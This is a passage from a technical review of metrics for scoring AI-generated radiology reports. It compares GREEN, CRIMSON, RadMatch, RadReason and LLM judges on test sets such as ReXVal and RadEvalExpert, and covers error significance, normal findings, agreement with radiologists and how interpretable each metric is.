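The same study tests whether scores fall steadily as errors get worse, a property called monotonicity. Li and colleagues rewrote each of four reference reports at five levels: a change of style, a minor factual error, one significant error, several significant errors (usually three), and a logical contradiction within the report.

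Li and colleagues found that every metric they tested scored minor factual errors lower than changes of style, and several significant errors lower than one. But every metric scored one significant error higher than minor errors, and a contradiction higher than several significant errors. They attribute this to the amount of text that changes. The minor errors often involved a lot of rewording, while the single significant error was a small edit in an otherwise identical report.

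Each average comes from only four pairs, so this is closer to an illustration than a measurement. The intended order, which treats a contradiction as worse than several errors, is also open to question. In the published example of several errors, a report that rules out effusions and pneumonia is changed to one with a consolidation, a moderate effusion and a small pneumothorax. In the example of a contradiction, the report says that a catheter has been removed and later describes it as badly positioned. A reader would probably notice the contradiction and ask about it, so some radiologists would reject that ranking. The reversal between minor errors and a single significant one is more worrying, because the significant error should clearly score lower.

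### Judges that find too much

Language models that don't use GREEN's formula might do better. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (June 2026), Lu and colleagues tested eight of them on the 400 ReEvalMed pairs. Each model listed the differences between the two reports in a pair and labelled each difference critical, significant or insignificant. A pair counted as significant if any difference was labelled critical or significant, and as harmless if the model listed only insignificant ones.

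This turns both measures into percentages of correct answers, so higher is better. Discrimination is now the share of significant pairs that a model identifies as significant, and robustness is the share of harmless pairs that it identifies as harmless. Lu and colleagues tested each model with one pass and with two. In the one-pass method, the model listed and labelled the differences together. In the two-pass method, it first listed them and then labelled each one in a separate call, using criteria for that type of difference.

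| Judge model | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 86.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
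| MedGemma-4B, trained for the task | 75.5% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 90.5% |

Without special training, most judge models caught nearly all the significant errors but also flagged harmless rewording. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both measures in one pass. Qwen3-8B's 96.5% discrimination means very little because it labeled so many differences significant.

If 200 of 1,000 drafts contained a significant error and the other 800 differed from the reference only in harmless ways, GPT-5.1 would, at the one-pass rates, flag 197 of the bad drafts and 460 of the good ones, so 70% of its flags would be false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag 183 bad drafts and 128 good ones. A generator trained on GPT-5.1's flags would mostly learn to copy the reference's wording.

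These false alarm figures may be somewhat too high. Under the published rule, a pair counts as harmless only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference. The rule doesn't cover cases where the judge finds no difference, which would be a good response to a synonym. If such answers counted as failures, some of the low robustness figures reflect the scoring rule rather than an overreaction to rewording.

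The second pass mostly traded one type of error for the other. It made GPT-5.1 more tolerant of differences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant. One likely reason is that a single wrong label is enough to make a harmless pair count as an error that matters. If a judge labels harmless differences correctly 90% of the time and the first pass lists three of them, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time. The more differences a model lists in the first pass, the more chances it has to mislabel one in the second.

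Training worked better. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make 4,000 pairs from 2,000 reference reports, matching each report with one version containing a significant error and another containing a harmless change. A clinician reviewed 400 of these pairs and accepted 93%. The small models first learned the output format and then learned to prefer the correct significance label to the opposite one. With two passes, Qwen3-8B's robustness rose from 9.0% to 70.5%, while its discrimination fell from 95.5% to 78.5%. This trade-off is good for ranking models but questionable for safety checks, because the trained model misses about one in five significant errors.

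The trained models may also have learned the particular standard of significance used in ReEvalMed. Claude wrote the instructions for the training pairs after analysing the test pairs, although Lu and colleagues told it not to reuse or paraphrase the test pairs. They also tested on 50 pairs from another collection, Open-i, but that test was too easy to show whether this had happened, because the trained MedGemma-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got every pair right.

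Lu and colleagues also tested existing metrics, choosing for each the cut-off score that best separated the two kinds of pair. CRIMSON reached 75.0% discrimination and 80.5% robustness, GREEN reached 53.5% and 41.5%, and BLEU reached 19% on both. These figures overstate performance because the cut-offs were chosen on the same 400 pairs. Even so, this test is better evidence for CRIMSON than RadJudge is, because CRIMSON's developers were not involved in it. CRIMSON's average accuracy was 77.8% and the best trained model's was 78.5%, a difference well within the margin of error of about four percentage points on each.

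The commercial judges in this comparison all date from 2025, and newer ones are not necessarily better at telling harmless changes from serious ones. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, they saw no clear gain over open models in agreement with radiologists.

### The same error in different patients

Both ReEvalMed and GREEN's prompt rely on the assumption that an error's significance can be determined from the two reports alone. This is nearly true for some differences, such as a missed tension pneumothorax, which is serious in any patient, or a swapped synonym, which is always harmless. But the importance of many other findings depends on who the patient is and what the doctor wants to know.

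The spine finding in the invented case is one of these, since a radiologist might put it in a higher class for a patient with back pain. The table shows how the CRIMSON scores would change if only that class changed.

| Weight of the spine finding | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Changing one weight reverses the ranking, so the calculation has to account for context somewhere, but the last row also shows the risk of doing so. Even for a patient with back pain, most doctors would surely prefer a draft that omits wear and tear to one that names the wrong lung. The penalty for naming the wrong side is too mild, which was harder to see while A had a perfect score.

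How much an error matters depends on the setting as well as the patient. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* proposes weights that each site can adjust. An emergency department would put most weight on finding anything acute, while a cancer clinic would care more about exact descriptions and changes since the last scan. Adjustable weights are sensible for a hospital choosing a product for its own use, but they make published scores harder to compare, and a company could pick the weights that suit its own model. Reporting the number of errors in each class along with the weighted total would let readers apply their own weights.

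Weighting errors by significance can also make a metric look worse, depending on the target. Huang and colleagues had their judge, Jev, rate the significance of each discrepancy and used the ratings to weight its score. On 100 chest X-ray reports, weighting lowered the score's agreement (Kendall's τ) with radiologists' counts of *all* errors by 0.129. It raised agreement with counts of significant errors from 0.343 to 0.396, but that gain is small enough to be chance. Baharoon and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from CRIMSON's weights, which raised agreement with counts of significant errors from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80 across four sets of 50 reports. A study that reports only agreement with total errors will tend to favour metrics that ignore significance. Radiologists also disagree about which errors are significant, which limits how well any set of weights can perform.

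### Whether normal findings should count

CRIMSON does not score normal findings. Baharoon and colleagues argue that scoring them would add noise, because radiologists differ in how many they write down, and would let a generator raise its score by listing many of them.

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides good support for the argument about noise. The team used a language model to rewrite reference reports in 12 styles, for example with shorter lists of normal findings or less anatomical detail. Radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a difference that could change clinical decisions in only six. The team then scored nine report generators on four datasets against both sets of references and measured how much each metric's average scores moved, relative to that metric's usual spread. Of the five metrics the paper concentrates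 on, CRIMSON moved least, at 0.083, followed by GREEN (0.245), RaTEScore (0.384), RadCliQ (0.512) and RadGraph F1 (0.741).

One example shows how normal findings can dominate a GREEN score. A generated report missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but correctly described several structures as normal. It scored 0.833, which is what GREEN gives for five matched findings and one significant error. When the reference summed up the normal findings in a general phrase, GREEN no longer matched any of them, and the same report scored zero.

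Such shifts can change which model ranks first. With shorter lists of normal findings in the MIMIC-CXR references, CheXOne rose from third to first on RadCliQ, and the previous leader, Libra, fell to second. CRIMSON's rankings rarely changed by more than chance would explain. Its scores still changed when the references were cut down to the essentials, perhaps because the shorter versions also omit some minor abnormalities. A metric that ignores normal findings will be stable when they change, so stability alone can't show that ignoring them is right.

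CRIMSON doesn't penalize a draft for leaving out normal findings, which Corbière and colleagues think is wrong in one important case. A *pertinent negative* is a normal finding that answers the doctor's question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" on a scan for a suspected clot. RadMatch counts a missing pertinent negative as an error and ignores only routine normal findings. In IU-Xray, a public collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, RadMatch classed about half of the significant findings in the reference reports as pertinent negatives.

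CRIMSON misses less than this suggests. If a draft says "no pulmonary embolism" when there is one, CRIMSON records a missing finding, and if a draft invents a clot, it records a false one. But if the reference rules out a clot and the draft doesn't mention one, CRIMSON detects no error. This omission is less dangerous than a false statement, because a doctor who finds no answer in the report can ask for one. Still, CRIMSON can't distinguish a generator that answers the doctor's question in such cases from one that never addresses it.

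A metric can include pertinent negatives without rewarding reports padded with normal findings, at least if it counts errors and gives no credit for correct statements. When Corbière and colleagues added five generic normal statements to each of 200 candidate reports, RadMatch's error count rose by just 0.08 per report. GREEN's score fell slightly, by 0.06, so long lists of normal findings don't reliably raise it either.

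RadMatch's rule is better when the metric is given the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. Without that reason, deciding which normal findings are pertinent is guesswork, and many public reports give a vague reason or none. RadSEM's compromise is to give all normal findings together a tenth of the score. This works without the reason for the scan, but it gives "no pulmonary embolism" no more weight than "the ribs are intact".

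## How far metric scores agree with radiologists

RadJudge and ReEvalMed test metrics on cases written to be difficult. Most studies instead use Kendall's τ to measure how closely a metric agrees with radiologists who have marked a set of candidate reports. The result depends heavily on which reports the radiologists marked and what they recorded.

### Six sets of marked reports

| Test set | Candidate reports | Source of the candidates | What radiologists recorded |
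|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, for 50 chest X-rays | Real reports on other patients | Error counts from six radiologists |
| RadEvalExpert | 624, for 208 chest X-ray studies | Three report generators | Error counts |
| RadEvalX | 100, for 100 chest X-rays | One report generator | Error counts that two radiologists agreed on |
| RaTE-Eval | 370 paragraphs in the test set | Text pairs from nine types of imaging | A quality score from 0 to 5 |
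| RadPref | 200, for 100 chest X-rays | MedGemma and a GPT model | Ratings from 1 to 5 and a list of errors, from three radiologists |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300, for 100 CT scans | Reference reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote with errors | Every error and a ranking, from two radiologists per report |

Radiologists, not AI, wrote the candidate reports in ReXVal. For each reference, Yu and colleagues chose four reports on other patients, each the highest-scoring on a different metric. These candidates read like any other report, and their errors come from describing the wrong patient. How candidates are chosen also affects the results. Baharoon and colleagues found that BLEU's τ with counts of significant errors was 0.52 on the 50 candidates chosen for their BLEU scores and only 0.13 on the 50 chosen for their RadGraph scores. CRIMSON's τ stayed between 0.61 and 0.71 across all four groups.

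RadEvalExpert is closer to how researchers use metrics, because its candidates come from three report generators, CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the CheXpert-Plus model. Xu and colleagues included 148 Findings sections and 60 Impressions, and added a category for unclear writing to the usual six error categories. RadEvalX adds two to the usual six, for added and omitted uncertainty. Its 100 candidates include only 78 different texts, probably because the generator wrote the same normal report for many patients.

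RaTE-Eval, from Zhao and colleagues, has the widest coverage, with 22 body regions, but it labels paragraphs with general quality scores. It also labels a set of single sentences with the share of possible errors each contains.

In MetricEval-BodyCT, the CT set from Corbière and colleagues, the three candidate reports for each scan have the same style and similar lengths. Each contains between zero and seven inserted errors, so most of its content is still correct. By RadMatch's count, candidates correctly convey 90% of the critical and urgent findings in this set, compared with 42% in ReXVal and 20% in RadEvalExpert. A metric that can rank bad reports may be unable to distinguish a good report from a nearly perfect one, and that ability will matter more as report generators improve.

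### ReXVal in 2024

When Ostmeier and colleagues introduced GREEN in 2024, they compared metrics with the radiologists' counts of all errors in ReXVal. BLEU had a τ of 0.35, RadCliQ 0.61 and GREEN 0.63. GREEN's lead over RadCliQ was well within the margin of error.

The number of errors that GREEN's judge model found agreed with radiologists much better than the GREEN score did, with a τ of 0.79 compared with 0.63. Agreement between the radiologists was 0.81. Since the count and the score come from the same model output, the gap between them is due to the score's formula. On this test, at least, a language model ranked reports by number of errors about as well as a radiologist.

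Ostmeier and colleagues also report a range of 0.48 to 0.64 for agreement between radiologists, apparently for counts split by type of error. They call GREEN's score of 0.63 competitive with that range, but it is well below their other figure, 0.81.

Raters can also agree on the order of reports while differing widely in how many errors they count. Two ReXVal radiologists typically differed by 0.83 significant errors per report, when the average report had only 1.17. If one radiologist always counted one more error than another, their τ would still be 1. In tests on RadEvalExpert, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* found that most judge models counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six and too few when radiologists had found more. A high τ therefore supports using a metric to rank reports, but it doesn't mean that a radiologist would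 count the same number of errors as the metric.

### Results on newer test sets

Each column of the next table gives τ for one test set and one type of error count, so figures can be compared within a column but not across a row. All the figures come from Corbière and colleagues, who took some from earlier papers and calculated the rest.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | CT, all errors | CT, significant errors |
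|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not reported | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
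| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | -0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The older metrics agree fairly well with radiologists on ReXVal but barely at all on RadEvalExpert. The switch from counting all errors to counting only significant ones doesn't explain the difference, because agreement was also low when Huang and colleagues compared the same metrics with counts of all errors in RadEvalExpert, with a τ of 0.014 for RadGraph F1 and 0.143 for RadCliQ.

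RadMatch leads in every column, but its 0.79 on ReXVal is no higher than GREEN's error count achieved in 2024. RadMatch reports a count and GREEN a ratio, so part of RadMatch's lead over GREEN in that column comes from the type of score. RadMatch also reached 0.79 with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5.2, the model that CRIMSON uses, so a stronger judge model doesn't explain the lead. The newer sets provide better evidence for RadMatch, and on RadEvalExpert its τ is more than twice that of any other metric in the table.

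Corbière and colleagues developed both RadMatch and the CT set, so an outside test is valuable. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch with a different judge model on RadEvalX. RadMatch reached 0.491 on significant errors, ahead of RadFact (0.398) and GREEN (0.347). On 200 randomly selected RadEvalExpert candidates, it reached 0.485, against 0.186 for RadFact.

RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON disappears when the target is the radiologists' overall opinion. RadPref has two candidate reports for each patient, so researchers can check whether a metric's scores for the two differ in the same way as the radiologists' ratings. RadMatch and CRIMSON both had a τ of 0.64 on this test. RadMatch gives whole-number scores, and it scored the two candidates equally in 26 of the 100 cases.

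### Rankings that don't transfer

CRIMSON is newer than GREEN, takes more account of clinical context, and scores at least slightly higher in every column above. However, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* found that GREEN scored higher than CRIMSON on two test sets with three judge models.

| Judge model | GREEN, RadEvalExpert errors | CRIMSON, RadEvalExpert errors | GREEN, RaTE-Eval ratings | CRIMSON, RaTE-Eval ratings |
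|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.332 | 0.264 | 0.420 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.319 | 0.263 | 0.344 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.201 | 0.432 | 0.295 |

RadEvalExpert appears in both tables with opposite results. Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON with GPT-5.2 and GREEN with its own much smaller model, while the tests here use the same judge for both metrics and cover only the Findings sections. Corbière and colleagues also calculated τ for each section separately, using only the studies whose three candidates the metric scored differently. GREEN did better than CRIMSON on Findings (0.28 to 0.23) and worse on Impressions (0.11 to 0.17), so the ranking of the two metrics can depend on which section is tested.

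The RaTE-Eval result is less surprising. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON's rules for chest X-rays, and only 36 of the test's 370 paragraphs describe X-rays of any kind. CRIMSON also ignores normal findings, which may well influence a radiologist's general impression of quality.

Training a judge on one test set can make this problem worse. In the same study, an open model, Qwen3-30B, was trained on RaTE-Eval's ratings. Its τ was 0.578 on the RaTE-Eval test set, higher than any untrained judge's, but only 0.185 on RadEvalExpert.

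Even with a good judge model, a metric's agreement with radiologists varies by type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the study's own metric, VERT, agreed fairly well with their ratings of CT reports (0.559) but much less well with those of reports on CT angiography, which images blood vessels (0.358). A hospital evaluating liver MRI reports should therefore be wary of choosing a metric for its result on chest X-rays, and would do better to have its own radiologists rate a sample of the reports.

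### Counting findings without reading them

Huang and colleagues found a more basic problem by testing a baseline that ignores whether anything in a report is true. It counts the findings in the two reports and predicts more errors when the total is higher.

| Metric | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalX, significant errors | RadEvalExpert, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
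| Jev, one question per statement | 0.573 | 0.346 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| RadCliQ | 0.375 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Finding count | 0.288 | 0.123 | 0.261 | 0.209 |
| BERTScore | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

On RadEvalExpert, counting findings predicted the total number of errors better than GREEN did, 0.261 to 0.180. On significant errors the two were about level, and on RadEvalX GREEN was clearly better. (GREEN's figure for significant errors in RadEvalExpert differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate run.)

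The baseline works because longer reports offer more chances for error. Suppose one patient's reference has four findings and another's has 12, and a generator gets a quarter of the findings wrong for both. The first draft has one error and the second has three, so a radiologist's error count ranks the first draft higher. The baseline does too, without using the content of either report. GREEN scores both drafts 0.75, because three matches out of four is the same proportion as nine out of 12. GREEN's τ on RadEvalExpert is therefore low partly because GREEN measures a proportion, while the radiologists' error counts are totals.

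Length matters even more on ReXVal. Corbière and colleagues found that the candidate's word count, without any reference report, had a τ of 0.59 with the radiologists' error counts, higher than RadGraph F1 or ROUGE-L and just below RadCliQ. This casts doubt on years of work that treated a τ of around 0.6 on ReXVal as a sign of clinical understanding. Word count doesn't explain the τ of 0.79 for the best error counts, though, and its τ is only 0.02 on the CT set, where candidates for the same scan have similar lengths.

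One remedy is to compare only candidate reports for the same study. The usual calculation compares every candidate with every other, which makes 194,376 pairs for RadEvalExpert's 624 candidates. Only 624 of those pairs, about one in 300, are for the same study. The rest compare reports for different studies, which isn't needed to choose between report generators.

When only reports for the same study are compared, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on significant errors falls from 0.27 to 0.10. Some older metrics may do better in such comparisons. In an analysis they describe as within-study, Xu and colleagues found a τ of 0.195 for GREEN, 0.160 for BERTScore and 0.153 for BLEU, whereas across all pairs BERTScore and BLEU had shown no significant relationship with the radiologists' counts. The margins of error are about 0.1 either way. Xu and colleagues also left out any study in which a metric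 gave tied scores, so each metric's figure covers a different set of studies. According to Corbière and colleagues, the code for this analysis also pools reports from the remaining studies. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that GREEN's advantage over simple word overlap shrinks when the metrics are used to choose between drafts for one patient.

Jev also scored higher than the finding count within studies (0.205 versus 0.101) on a related measure that treats ties as zero. Huang and colleagues tried to compare Jev with RadMatch in the same way, but their sample had only 69 suitable pairs, too few to distinguish the two.

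### When radiologists disagree

In the CT set, the two radiologists who read each report agreed more on the number of errors (τ = 0.69) than on the number of significant errors (τ = 0.40). An error is a difference in what the two texts assert, which a careful reader can mostly check. Whether it is significant depends on what a doctor would do next, and two radiologists can reasonably make different assumptions about that. One may consider a small extra cyst harmless, while the other expects the referring doctor to order an ultrasound.

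Part of the gap is probably statistical. Radiologists recorded an average of 2.64 errors per reading but only 0.77 significant ones, so many reports must have had no significant errors. A single borderline decision then moves a report out of that large group and changes its rank relative to every other report in it. Such a decision matters less for total counts, which range widely because Corbière and colleagues inserted different numbers of errors.

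Radiologists' agreement on the significance of errors isn't always low. In RadPref it was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for all errors. It may have helped that the three radiologists were all chest specialists, that they judged only chest X-rays, or that the labels distinguished urgent, actionable and less important findings.

RadMatch's agreement with radiologists on significant CT errors (0.45) is higher than the radiologists' agreement with each other (0.40), but the difference is small enough to be chance, and Corbière and colleagues describe the two as on par. Even a real difference would not show that RadMatch recognises these errors better than a radiologist, because the radiologists' own inconsistency could explain it. Suppose each radiologist's count reflects a shared standard plus some personal inconsistency. Both radiologists' inconsistencies lower their agreement with each other, but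 only one radiologist's inconsistency lowers agreement with a perfectly consistent metric.

A rough calculation shows how high such a metric could score. If the radiologists' inconsistencies are independent and their counts correlate with each other at $\rho$ (the ordinary correlation coefficient), a metric that followed the shared standard exactly would correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{\rho}$. For normally distributed scores,

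$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

A τ of 0.40 therefore corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.59. Its square root is 0.77, which converts back to a τ of 0.56. The same steps turn 0.69, the agreement on all errors, into 0.78. These ceilings are approximate because error counts are small whole numbers, but RadMatch's 0.45 and 0.53 are both well below them. Agreement between radiologists is a useful yardstick for whether a metric could replace a second reader, but a metric can score above it.

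The metrics are most clearly weak where radiologists agree with each other but not with the metrics. The CT radiologists also ranked each scan's three candidates by how well the Impression answered the referring doctor's question. Their agreement with each other was 0.67, while the best metric, CRIMSON, reached 0.39. On the number of wrong locations, the type of error in candidate B, the radiologists' agreement was 0.66 and no metric got above 0.20. The result for wrong locations is weaker evidence against the metrics, because it compares their overall scores with one type of error, and only 20 scans had candidates that differed in it. The result for the doctor's question is harder to dismiss, since answering that question is one of the main purposes of a report.

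### Is correlation the right test?

The best argument for correlation with radiologists is that it lets radiologists, rather than the designers of the metric or the test, decide which errors are serious. For example, every inserted error was significant under the original plan for the CT set, so a test that relied on that plan would have penalised metrics for agreeing with the radiologists.

Li and colleagues, who built ReEvalMed, have questioned how reliable ReXVal is. They also found that GREEN, whose τ of 0.63 on ReXVal looks reasonable, gave almost the same average score to dangerous errors and harmless changes on ReEvalMed's pairs. The correlation can miss this problem because a metric can rank reports by their total number of errors without separating the errors that matter from those that don't. Comparing metrics only with counts of significant errors would help, but radiologists agree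 least on those counts.

*RadSEM* objects that radiologists' error counts depend on conventions, such as how they divide a report into findings and how they add up the errors, so Candidate B can have one error or two. It recommends also using tests in which the correct order is known in advance, like its own five increasingly altered versions of each report. But conventions sometimes make little difference. When Huang and colleagues removed the two uncertainty categories from RadEvalX's counts, the τ of the metrics they rechecked changed by at most 0.01. They couldn't test the choice between one error and two in the same way, because RadEvalX records only the final counts.

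Ostmeier and colleagues avoided error counting by showing two radiologists pairs of generated reports for the same chest X-ray and asking which they preferred. When the radiologists agreed, the GREEN score matched their choice 62% of the time and GREEN's error count matched it 57% of the time, whereas on ReXVal the error count had done better than the score. Neither result was clearly better than chance, because the test started with only 100 pairs and excluded those on which the radiologists disagreed.

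## Showing which findings drive a score

A metric that agrees well with radiologists overall can still score a particular report wrongly. To catch the error, a person has to see which findings produced the score and check them against the two reports. Developers call many metrics interpretable, but they mean four different things by it, and only one reliably connects a score to findings.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

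Some metrics give a score on a meaningful scale. RadCliQ predicts how many errors radiologists would find, so a score of 2 is easier to understand than a BLEU score of 0.3, but it doesn't show which errors those are. Ostmeier and colleagues say RadCliQ is hard to interpret partly because its weights are unknown. Knowing them would not help much, since they apply to scores such as BLEU and BERTScore, which don't identify errors either.

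*Sub-scores* break the total down by type of error or by attribute. *GEMA-Score* calculates separate F1 scores for diseases, locations, severity and uncertainty. Candidate B, which puts the effusion on the wrong side, would lose points for location but not for disease. The reader would then know to look for a location error but would still have to find it in the report.

*A written explanation* describes the mistake in a sentence, such as "the effusion is on the right instead of the left". This is the easiest kind to read. However, the same language model usually generates both the explanation and the score, or the error counts used to calculate the score, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches them.

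A *record* lists the findings, the matches between them and a verdict on each. Ordinary code then calculates the score from that list. Only a record guarantees that the stated reasons produced the score, although those reasons may still be wrong.

| What the metric provides | Metrics | What a user would learn about candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful scale | RadCliQ | The predicted number of errors |
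| Sub-scores | RadReason, GEMA-Score | There is an error of location |
| Written explanation | GREEN, RadReason | The effusion is on the wrong side |
| Record | RadSEM, RadMatch | Which two statements disagree, and how much this changes the score |

### Training a model to give reasons

RadReason counts errors of each of the six ReXVal types and gives a written reason for each count. In one of the paper's examples, it counts one omission and gives the reason "the report failed to mention left-sided effusion".

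The model learned to do this from 3,968 reports that GPT-4 wrote, with varying numbers of errors, from 1,000 real ones. For each report, it writes several answers, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward. *RadReason* adds up three rewards:

- *Reasoning.* A pattern-matching rule checks that the text covers all six error types, looking for phrases such as "Step 1: false prediction".
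- *Format.* The answer must contain one block of reasoning and exactly one number for each error type.
- *Accuracy.* Each count earns more the closer it is to the correct one. If the model's count is $p$ and the correct count is $t$, the reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - t)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right)$$

A correct count scores 1, a count off by one scores 0.14, and a count off by two scores almost 0. A similar term compares the totals. Training also gives extra weight to the error types that the model is currently worst at counting.

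None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning is true. If the model correctly counts one wrong location in candidate B and no other errors, it earns the same reward whether it attributes the error to the effusion or to the heart. Sound reasoning probably makes correct counts more likely, so training may well improve both. RadReason did about as well on ReXVal as metrics that use GPT-4, but ReXVal can't show whether RadReason's reasons are right, because the dataset's radiologists recorded only error counts.

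### Is GREEN interpretable enough?

The program that calculates a GREEN score uses the judge model's counts and ignores its explanations. Anyone can recalculate the score from the counts, but the explanations may not cover every error that affected it. If the judge counts two wrong locations and explains only one, the score still includes both.

Xu and colleagues call GREEN interpretable because it gives a structured summary of errors. The judge's output includes a count for each of six error types, which RadReason overlooks when it says GREEN has no sub-scores. One of the six types is wrong severity, although GEMA-Score objects that GREEN doesn't explicitly deal with severity. Li and colleagues make a stronger objection when they call the six types coarse, because "wrong location" covers both an effusion on the wrong side and a nodule that is slightly too high in the correct lobe.

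*RadSEM* praises GREEN as a tool for reviewing errors but notes that its judge follows no fixed rule for what counts as a separate finding or a partial match, so a reader who sees one decision can't predict the next. The most serious objection for anyone checking a score comes from Corbière and colleagues, who note that GREEN doesn't link its explanations to particular sentences. The reader has to search both reports for the evidence, which takes much longer for a CT report than for a four-line chest X-ray report.

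GREEN's summary of typical errors across a whole test set can give developers specific problems to work on. For each type of error, GREEN groups similar explanations and shows some from the largest group. In the published sample, the typical omission is scarring in the upper lobes of the lungs, and the typical location error is an opacity placed in the wrong lobe of the right lung.

The sample also contains mistakes by the judge. Under invented comparisons, the judge lists the candidate's mention of a discussion between doctors, which isn't a comparison with an earlier image. Under wrong severity, it lists only "Bilateral pleural effusion", without explaining what was wrong with the severity. The summary also shows only the largest group, so it will miss a mistake that is dangerous but rare.

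GREEN's counts of each error type are less reliable than its total. Its accuracy against the average radiologist on ReXVal was 34% for false findings, 38% for omissions and between 54% and 68% for the other types. The radiologists didn't agree closely either, so these accuracies are less poor than they seem. Individual radiologists' counts of false findings differed from the average by 0.28 to 0.67 per report, and GREEN's differed by 0.36.

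There is less evidence about the explanations themselves. Ostmeier and colleagues compared them with GPT-4's explanations of the same reports and found a BERTScore of 0.83. This suggests the smaller model imitates GPT-4 well, but GPT-4 may be wrong, and BERTScore hardly changes when "left" becomes "right".

Researchers already use GREEN's components to interpret their results. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) compares two versions of a CT report generator, one of which also uses a classifier's output. Over 3,039 test cases, GREEN counted 253 more matched findings for the version with the classifier, an increase of 1.43%, or about one for every 12 reports. The paper calls this clinically meaningful. It may be, but GREEN's matched findings can include normal ones, so someone would have to read the lists of findings to know how many of the extra matches were abnormalities.

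### How RadMatch builds its record

Of the two metrics that keep a full record, RadSEM is harder to check by hand because the credit for one match can depend on the statement's other matches. RadMatch's main score is a count of errors, so a reader can reproduce it by adding up the errors in the record. RadMatch builds this record in four steps.

**Extraction.** A language model reads each report separately and lists its findings. Each entry says whether the finding is normal or abnormal and gives its wording, side, change over time, measurements and significance tier. There are four tiers, which Corbière and colleagues adapted from American College of Radiology guidance:

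- *Critical* findings need communication within minutes, such as a pneumothorax.
- *Urgent* findings need attention within hours or days, such as pneumonia with consolidation.
- *Notable* findings need follow-up, further tests or treatment, such as an enlarged heart.
- *Routine* findings need none of these.

Because the tier depends on the reason for the scan, "no pneumothorax" is routine in general screening but critical after an injury.

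**Matching.** The model then groups findings that concern the same abnormality, even when the reports conflict or one report splits it into several findings. A finding can match one on the opposite side, but only if the other report has no counterpart on the same side. For example, if the reference has opacities in both lower lobes and the candidate has only the left one, the left opacities match and the right one counts as missed. Software checks that the model has accounted for every finding and re-prompts it if not. This catches findings the model dropped, but not matches that make no clinical sense.

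**Grading.** RadMatch compares matched findings on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, severity, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurements. Fixed rules handle status, side and some of the numbers, and the language model grades the rest. A difference is *major* if it would change the patient's management and *minor* if the candidate is partly right. For sizes, a rule flags differences of more than 20% and at least 2 mm, and the model decides whether they matter. If a lung nodule is 5 mm in the reference and 7 mm in the candidate, the difference is major because it crosses the 6 mm threshold in follow-up guidelines.

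Each match is judged correct, partial or incorrect. Unmatched findings are either missing from the candidate or unsupported by the reference. An error takes the highest tier of the findings involved. For example, "no pulmonary oedema" in the candidate would be routine by itself, but it is an urgent error if it contradicts an urgent finding of oedema in the reference. The main score is the number of errors above the routine tier.

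In the paper's worked example, a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs. The candidate report omits "no pulmonary embolism" (critical), wrongly states that the patient has no pulmonary oedema (urgent), and wrongly reports pneumonia (urgent). It also describes stable wear in the spine as worsening (routine). RadMatch therefore counts four errors, three of them significant.

Applied to the invented case, with no reason given for the X-ray, the published rules should produce this record:

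| Reference finding | Tier | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate left pleural effusion | Notable | Correct | Incorrect (wrong side) |
| No pneumothorax | Routine | Correct | Correct |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Notable | Correct | Correct |
| Degenerative changes of the spine | Routine | Missing | Correct |
| **All errors** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Significant errors** | | 0 | 1 |

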